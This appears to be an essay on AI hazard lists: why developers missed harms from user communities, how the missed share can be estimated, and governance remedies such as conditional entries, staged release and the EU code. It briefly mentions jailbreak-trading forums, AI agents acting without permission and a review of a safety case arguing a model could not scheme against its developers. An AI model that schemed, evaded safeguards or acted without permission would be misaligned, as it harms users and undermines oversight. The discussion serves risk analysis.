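*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compares recorded AI incidents with the reports that companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. These reports must describe risks that matter to investors. The paper sorts both the incidents and the reports into 24 types of risk. Its data include filings from before and after 1,901 incidents.

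Companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk beforehand in 44.8% of these incidents. They disclosed it only afterwards in another 5.2%, and never in the remaining 50%. They missed the risk in 44% of incidents that arose from a system's own capabilities and 58% of those that arose from people's interaction with it. This agrees with the table, where the harms people do to one another or themselves through a model are harder to find in the developer's documents.

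Filings are an incomplete list of hazards because they are meant to protect investors, so a company can leave out a serious danger to users if it does not expect the danger to cost it much. The study also excludes companies that were not filing such reports, including OpenAI, which has more recorded incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet. The results are therefore better evidence of what large listed companies chose to tell investors than of what their safety staff could foresee.

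*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) examined 461,181 model cards on Hugging Face. Only 64,116 had a section on risks, and most of those still contained the blank template. In 2,672 cards, the risk section was not a copy of another card's.

The researchers then compared the risks that developers mentioned with those in academic lists and with 869 recorded incidents.

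| Type of risk | Developers' mentions | Researchers' lists | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | over 22% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Developers wrote too little about malicious use, which includes jailbreaks and deepfakes. But these shares come from three different collections, and one good sentence about fraud can cover many cases, so the shares do not show whether developers had warned about a given incident.

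The second row shows that a forecast can look wrong just because it was checked too early. The incidents run only to January 2025, a month after r/MyBoyfriendIsAI opened and before the surge in spiralism. At that point, researchers seemed too worried about overreliance.

Later evidence supports their concern. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) collected roughly 575,000 Reddit posts about AI harms from January 2025 to June 2026 and found psychological distress in 14% of them. Reddit posts and news reports are very different sources, so the difference between the 14% and the 2% does not measure growth. A check of the program that selected the posts found that about 30% of its selections did not describe an AI harm.

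Rowe and colleagues also compared users' complaints with the same list of 24 risk types, which experts at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had compiled from published research. At least one harm that users described, grief when a companion disappears or changes, was missing from the list. Researchers had published on the grief of Replika's users by early 2024, so the omission was more a failure to collect existing knowledge than a failure to foresee the harm. Posts about AI agents acting without permission rose steeply in early 2026, around the time OpenClaw became popular. The experts treated such problems as extensions of ordinary privacy and security risks, but users also worried that they could not tell what an agent had done.

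No single list of harms seems to have been enough for generative AI as a whole. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) reviewed 499 incidents, starting from a combination of earlier lists, but had to add a category for privacy and security and fill it from another published list. People had already named those harms, but a developer who relied on the first set of lists would have overlooked them.

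None of the system or model cards behind the table lists a user community as a source of risk, and newer company documents may not fill this gap. At least 12 companies had published safety frameworks by November 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. These frameworks set out the tests and safeguards that developers intend to use as their models become more capable. Greater capability is a sensible reason to test for weapons risks, but a community can form around a model that is no longer the most capable, as GPT-4o's supporters did.

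### How hindsight flatters old warnings

A vague sentence seems more impressive once a reader knows what happened. Allmendinger and colleagues showed how large this effect can be by matching incidents to the same filings in three ways. When they matched by 24 types of risk, 50% of the incidents had a matching filing, from either before or after the incident. The figure rose to 58% with seven broad categories, and to 74% when any mention of harm from AI counted.

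Almost half of the valid matches were based on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole. Without those matches, only a little over a fifth of the incidents had a specific earlier warning.

One way to limit this effect is to count a warning only if a member of staff who read it on release day would have done something differently. Weidinger and colleagues' example of an invented therapist passes because it suggests a test. The GPT-2 report's warning about malicious prompts also passes. A statement that a model "may be misused" fails, even though it covers half of the cases in the table. By this standard, several of the "partly" marks are generous.

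The table also lists only harms that occurred, so it cannot show how many warnings were about harms that never happened. Suppose one list has ten entries and another has 1,000, and both include the same eight hazards that later caused harm. Those eight make up 80% of the short list but only 0.8% of the long one, so a developer with time for ten tests would find the short list far more useful.

Longer lists can also become less informative. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research finding that companies' cybersecurity disclosures once gave some indication of later breaches. That link weakened after official guidance in 2011 led companies to disclose such risks whether or not they were particularly exposed.

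OpenAI or Character.AI may have named these groups in internal documents, so "not listed" in the table means only that no known public document named them. Without a published list, a company that now says it foresaw a problem cannot easily prove it.

To partly address this without revealing sensitive hazards, a developer could publish a digital fingerprint of its hazard list on release day. This short code changes if anyone edits the file, so if the developer later released the list, outsiders could confirm that the text was the original. The developer would have to release the whole list, including the warnings that proved wrong, because otherwise it could show only those that proved right.

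## Whether a hazard list can include groups that do not yet exist

Developers may have left the eight user communities off their lists because nobody looked for them, or because there was nothing to find before release. If somebody could have found these groups, developers need to search harder. Otherwise, a longer list will not help, and developers need ways to notice new groups as they form.

### The argument that nobody could have listed them

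The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An entry in a hazard list is useful only if it names a path from the model to a harm, because tests and controls act on paths.
2. In these cases, the path ran through things that a group of users shared, such as files, instructions and norms.
3. Those things depended on choices that members made after the model's release.
4. So no analyst could have named the path before release.

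Research on innovation supports the point about later choices. Lane gives two reasons why designers cannot anticipate every use of what they make. People combine a new tool with others in too many ways, and for too many tasks, for designers to consider them all. Designers also lack the experience that users draw on when they decide what a tool is good for.

Even a small number of tools and tasks can be combined in many ways. Suppose a chatbot's users have 20 other tools, combine the chatbot with one, two or three of them at a time, and have 50 tasks in mind. That makes 1,350 sets of tools and 67,500 pairings of a set with a task. An analyst who spent ten minutes on each pairing would need more than five years of full-time work, and would still have considered only tools that already existed.

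Lane also describes a loop in which new uses lead to new things. People design something for a purpose, and organisations change to spread it. New patterns of interaction form around it, and somebody notices that these patterns provide, or could provide, something nobody had planned. Somebody then designs a new thing to provide it, and the loop starts again.

One of Lane's examples is the printed advertisement. Johann Fust and Peter Schoeffer, who ran the first printing firm, in Mainz, printed mainly for the local archdiocese. To sell extra copies, they hired travelling representatives, who had to tell people in each town where they were staying and what they had for sale. The firm realised it could print this information. Its earliest surviving advertisement, from 1469, lists the books and invites buyers to an inn, whose name the representative wrote in by hand. Someone who studied the first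 press could have listed forbidden books as a hazard, but would have found it much harder to list misleading advertisements for books, because nobody yet travelled around selling printed books.

Stable Diffusion's users went through a similar loop. Stability AI controlled the model's release, but not what followed, as users began sharing adapters on Civitai and then offering bounties for adapters made to order.

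### Estimating what two reviewers missed

A developer might hope to estimate how many hazards its list omits without knowing what they are. Biologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate the size of an animal population when they cannot catch every animal. They catch, mark and release some animals, then check how many in a second catch are marked. The method also works for estimating what two people missed when they separately reviewed the same document.

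If reviewer A finds n₁ hazards, reviewer B finds n₂, and m hazards are on both lists, the estimated total is

N = n₁n₂/m.

Suppose reviewer A finds 40 hazards and reviewer B finds 30, with 24 in common. B found 24 of A's 40, or 60%. If B was equally likely to find any hazard, B's 30 should also be about 60% of the total, which makes the total about 50. Together the reviewers found 40 + 30 − 24 = 46, so they missed about four.

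Researchers at Bell Labs brought the method to software inspection in the early 1990s, according to El Emam, Laitenberger and Harbich (1999) in *The Application of Subjective Estimates of Effectiveness to Controlling Software Inspections*. A team can use the estimate to decide whether to inspect a document again, which matters because inspections find only 57% of defects on average.

The evidence on using two reviewers is mixed. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* concludes that no version of the method is accurate enough with fewer than four reviewers, and that the estimates are much too low. El Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, simulated two-person inspections and found that one version still led to better decisions than the usual practice of never reinspecting a document. Both findings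 can be right, since a rough estimate may be good enough for deciding whether to reinspect. Practical experience is limited, and a review of the field's first decade, *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, calls for more of it.

Estimates are too low when some defects are easier to find than others. In the example, suppose that 20 of the hazards were so obvious that both reviewers were bound to find them. Of the less obvious ones, A found 20, B found 10 and both found four, which gives an estimate of 20 × 10 ÷ 4 = 50. Adding the 20 obvious hazards brings the total to 70, so the reviewers missed 24 hazards instead of four. Two safety specialists who have read the same papers could easily be in this position.

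Hazards that do not exist yet are a more basic problem. El Emam and colleagues explain that the formula assumes a fixed population, with no births, deaths or migration. A hazard that a new community creates is like an animal born after the second catch, which could not have been in either catch. The estimate stays at 50 whether new communities create no hazards, ten or a thousand in the year after release, because it uses only three numbers, all fixed before release. Adding reviewers would improve the estimate of what existed on the day of the review, but would reveal nothing about later hazards.

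Reviewers can also judge how thorough they have been. El Emam and colleagues asked 30 engineers at Bosch Telecom what share of a program's defects they had found, and the median error in the resulting estimates was zero. But the engineers were judging a finished program, which the researchers note is probably easier than estimating the cost of software that barely exists. A hazard reviewer working before release has to judge user groups that may not exist yet.

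*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) presents a newer method that uses reports from users instead of experts. If people testing a program run into defects 500 times, and ten of the defects come up only once, the method puts the chance that the next user meets an unreported defect at 10/500, or 2%. This estimate is too high on average, which is the safer error, but in one simulation with 25 reports it was below the true value almost half of the time.

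Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas call the result a snapshot, valid for the software as it stands. A developer could take a new snapshot each month after release, and a jump from 2% to 8% would be reason to look for a new kind of use. This would work only if the people affected reported what had happened, and members of a secretive group may not.

### Whether the premises hold

Before ChatGPT came out, any developer could have listed "users will organise to defeat the safeguards" as a hazard, because users of earlier technologies had done similar things. Phone owners had traded ways to unlock their handsets, much as members of jailbreak forums trade prompts. Video-game players had published altered game files for years, which is close to what makers of adapters and merged models do. Software pirates had shown that copies survive after a website deletes the original.

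A defender of the impossibility argument can reply that such an entry is too general to use. It includes no probability or control, and nobody can test before release whether users will organise.

The reply is only partly right. Precedents suggest that a group will very probably form around a popular product with restrictions, although they are a poor guide to how much harm the group will do. A general entry can also justify precautions that do not depend on the details of the group. For example, a developer that expects some group to form can assign staff to look for it and release the model more slowly.

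These precautions cost money and delay the model's benefits. A general entry also applies equally to every release, so it does not help a developer decide where to be most careful. Lane and Maxfield's theory of "generative relationships", in which people come up with new uses, offers some help. Nobody can predict the uses in detail, but people can judge whether a relationship is likely to produce some. This is more likely if the participants share a focus, differ in what they know or have, want to keep working together, feel free to discuss their differences and have opportunities to act.

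Lane illustrates this with Aldo Manuzio, a Venetian printer and scholar who wanted to publish Greek philosophy. His partners were an experienced bookseller and a nobleman with political connections. Online eating-disorder groups and persona writers also shared an interest, in a companion that never refuses, and brought different knowledge to it. An analyst could have noticed this combination before anyone wrote an "anorexia coach" persona.

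A useful entry doesn't always have to name a path, because a control can act on something that many paths share. Removing adult pictures from the training data of the first Stable Diffusion would have made sexual deepfakes harder to produce, whichever website people used to trade adapters. An entry is more likely to need a path when it covers a protest campaign or a shared belief, because developers have no comparable ingredient to remove.

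The premise that these groups depend on choices people make after a model's release fits some groups better than others. Password thieves and makers of fake pornography had formed their habits before the models came out. Later choices can also be predictable, as when a shop expects customers to return faulty goods. The argument therefore has to assume that nobody could have predicted the choices in enough detail to act. This is plausible for the imagery of spiralism, but OpenAI did not need to predict spirals to test whether a model would urge users to post its words.

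Analysts could have named many of these paths in general terms, but they could not have known before release that their list was complete.

### Three ways to miss a hazard

The right remedy depends on why a developer missed a hazard.

| What went wrong | Example | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| There was nothing to know yet | The wording of particular spiralist seeds | Noticing the seeds soon after users posted them |
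| The developer did not look | Replika users' grief, as a guide to withdrawing GPT-4o | Studying the users of similar products |
| The developer listed it but did not act | Emotional reliance on GPT-4o | A test, a deadline and a person responsible |

A company that missed a hazard has a motive to claim that nobody could have foreseen it, while critics who have seen what happened may think it was obvious. Public records from before the release can often show who is right. For example, researchers had published a study of the Replika users' grief 19 months before OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o, so OpenAI could have known about that hazard.

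AI companies often seem not to look for new kinds of risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the published safety frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria. Most companies monitored between two and four kinds of risk, such as weapons and hacking. Every company scored between 0% and 10% on having a process for finding new kinds. Amazon and the Abu Dhabi AI company G42 mentioned that testing might reveal some, but neither described a way of searching for them.

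These scores measure written commitments, so a company that searches for new risks without publishing its methods would score badly. Some frameworks may also have improved since they were scored. But a company with a process for finding new risks has little reason to hide that the process exists.

A company's failure to act on a listed hazard can be harder to see from outside. OpenAI listed emotional reliance in August 2024 but took 14 months to add it to its standard safety tests. Bengio and colleagues cite research showing that even leading companies with formal safety frameworks often lack a system for connecting incidents to their safety documents. Without such a system, staff who handle a complaint may never learn that it matches an entry on the company's list.

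### Conditional entries

Developers can also prepare for a group without predicting that it will form, by writing a conditional entry that specifies what they will do if certain signs appear. For example, an entry could read, "If 100 accounts in a week post instructions for restoring a companion after an update, the product team will test the model with those instructions within 14 days." An analyst who knew only about Replika could have written this before r/MyBoyfriendIsAI opened.

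The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, contains a similar idea. The code is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Before putting a model on the market, a signatory must explain to the EU's AI Office why the risks are acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces this part of the code.

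Outside reviewers made a similar recommendation to Google DeepMind, which had argued that one of its models was not capable of scheming, or secretly working against its developers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that developers making any such argument define its limits and the events after which they should reopen it, such as model updates, jumps in capability and new information about threats. A developer could add the appearance of a new user group to these events.

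A quarterly review for warning signs is sometimes too slow. It would have been soon enough to notice r/ChatGPTJailbreak, whose members had been trading jailbreaks for about eight months when DALL-E 3 came out. But on ClawHub, attackers published more than 200 malicious skills within six days.

Somebody also has to choose the signs. A developer that watches only for petitions will miss people who grieve in private.

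### Releasing a model in stages

In a staged release, a developer gives a model to a limited number of people and widens access if nothing goes wrong. The EU code lists this as an example of a safeguard, along with initially withholding the model's parameters. Staged release works well for faults that affect people one at a time. If a fault seriously harms one user in 100,000, a trial with a million users produces about ten cases, while a release to 100 million would produce about 1,000.

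Hazards from communities are harder to detect in a trial, because a group needs enough people to keep going. Suppose one user in 10,000 would join a certain kind of forum, and the forum dies out if it has fewer than 500 members. A trial with a million users includes only 100 potential members, so no lasting forum forms and the hazard doesn't appear. A release to 100 million users reaches 10,000 potential members, enough that a forum could last.

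This may partly explain why OpenAI's staff saw people discuss misuse of GPT-2 during its staged release but found no direct misuse. GPT-2 was also much less capable than later models, so the trial's size and length cannot be the whole explanation. Developers could partly solve the problem by inviting existing groups to a trial, such as several hundred members of a companion forum, instead of the same number of strangers.

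### Watching communities and revising the list

The EU code also requires companies that sign it to monitor a model while it is on the market. They must consider a list of possible methods, which includes watching public forums, social media and software repositories for patterns of use, but they do not have to use that method.

They must also update their report to the AI Office if the model's use changes so much that their earlier reasons no longer hold. For their most capable models, they must update it at least every six months, with some exceptions. If a model contributes to someone's death, the company must send a first report within 10 days of learning that the model was involved. For serious harm to someone's mental or physical health, the limit is 15 days.

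These rules would have covered some of the eight cases better than others. The code includes public mental health and sexual images made without consent among the risks companies should consider. But this part of the code applies only to the most advanced models, so it might not cover a harmful community around a smaller one. The experts who led the drafting assumed this part would cover five to 15 companies.

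The code also ends monitoring when the developer retires the model, so monitoring would probably miss the harm that retiring it can cause. The code's list of possible sources of risk includes the number of end users and the number, skill and motivation of malicious actors. The list does not include users who organise, though companies may add to it.

Engineers in older industries use a longer timescale. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that a safety case should run from a system's development to its decommissioning. They criticise safety cases for advanced AI for concentrating on the moment of deployment. They also warn of "paper safety", in which a document merely confirms a decision managers have already made. A safety case that met their standard could treat a new user community as a reason to revise the hazard list, and would also cover the model's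 withdrawal.

This work needs to be someone's job. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code complained that nobody at the AI Office was responsible for following frontier AI developments and considering what they meant for the office's work. They recommended a foresight unit. A developer could give a few staff a similar role for user communities, with the authority to add entries to the hazard list and order tests.

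### Open weights, privacy and speech

Revising a hazard list does not change the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Bengio and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. A developer that learns of such a use can change its next model, but people may keep using the old one, as most users of Stable Diffusion did when version 2 came out.

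Developers of open-weight models therefore have to do more of the work before release. They could first offer the model as a hosted service for several months, so that communities begin to form while developers can still change or withdraw it. This would reveal jailbreaks and emotional attachment, but not what people do with the parameters themselves, such as training adapters or merging models.

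Monitoring communities can also harm their members. Bengio and colleagues warn that overly broad monitoring could lead to surveillance of legitimate research and ordinary use. Someone who posts about an AI partner may have told nobody else. If members learn that a company is reading their posts, they may move to private groups, where outsiders are less likely to notice that someone needs help.

The risk to free speech is greatest when a community criticises the company that is watching it. The #keep4o campaigners organised cancellations and complained to regulators. If OpenAI had treated protest as a warning sign, the staff looking for users in distress would also have been collecting information about the company's critics.

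A developer can reduce these problems by counting themes in public posts without storing names, and by asking moderators what worries them. It could also pay a university to monitor the communities and report only general patterns. These methods could reveal that a new kind of group had formed, though they would not help staff find one member in crisis.
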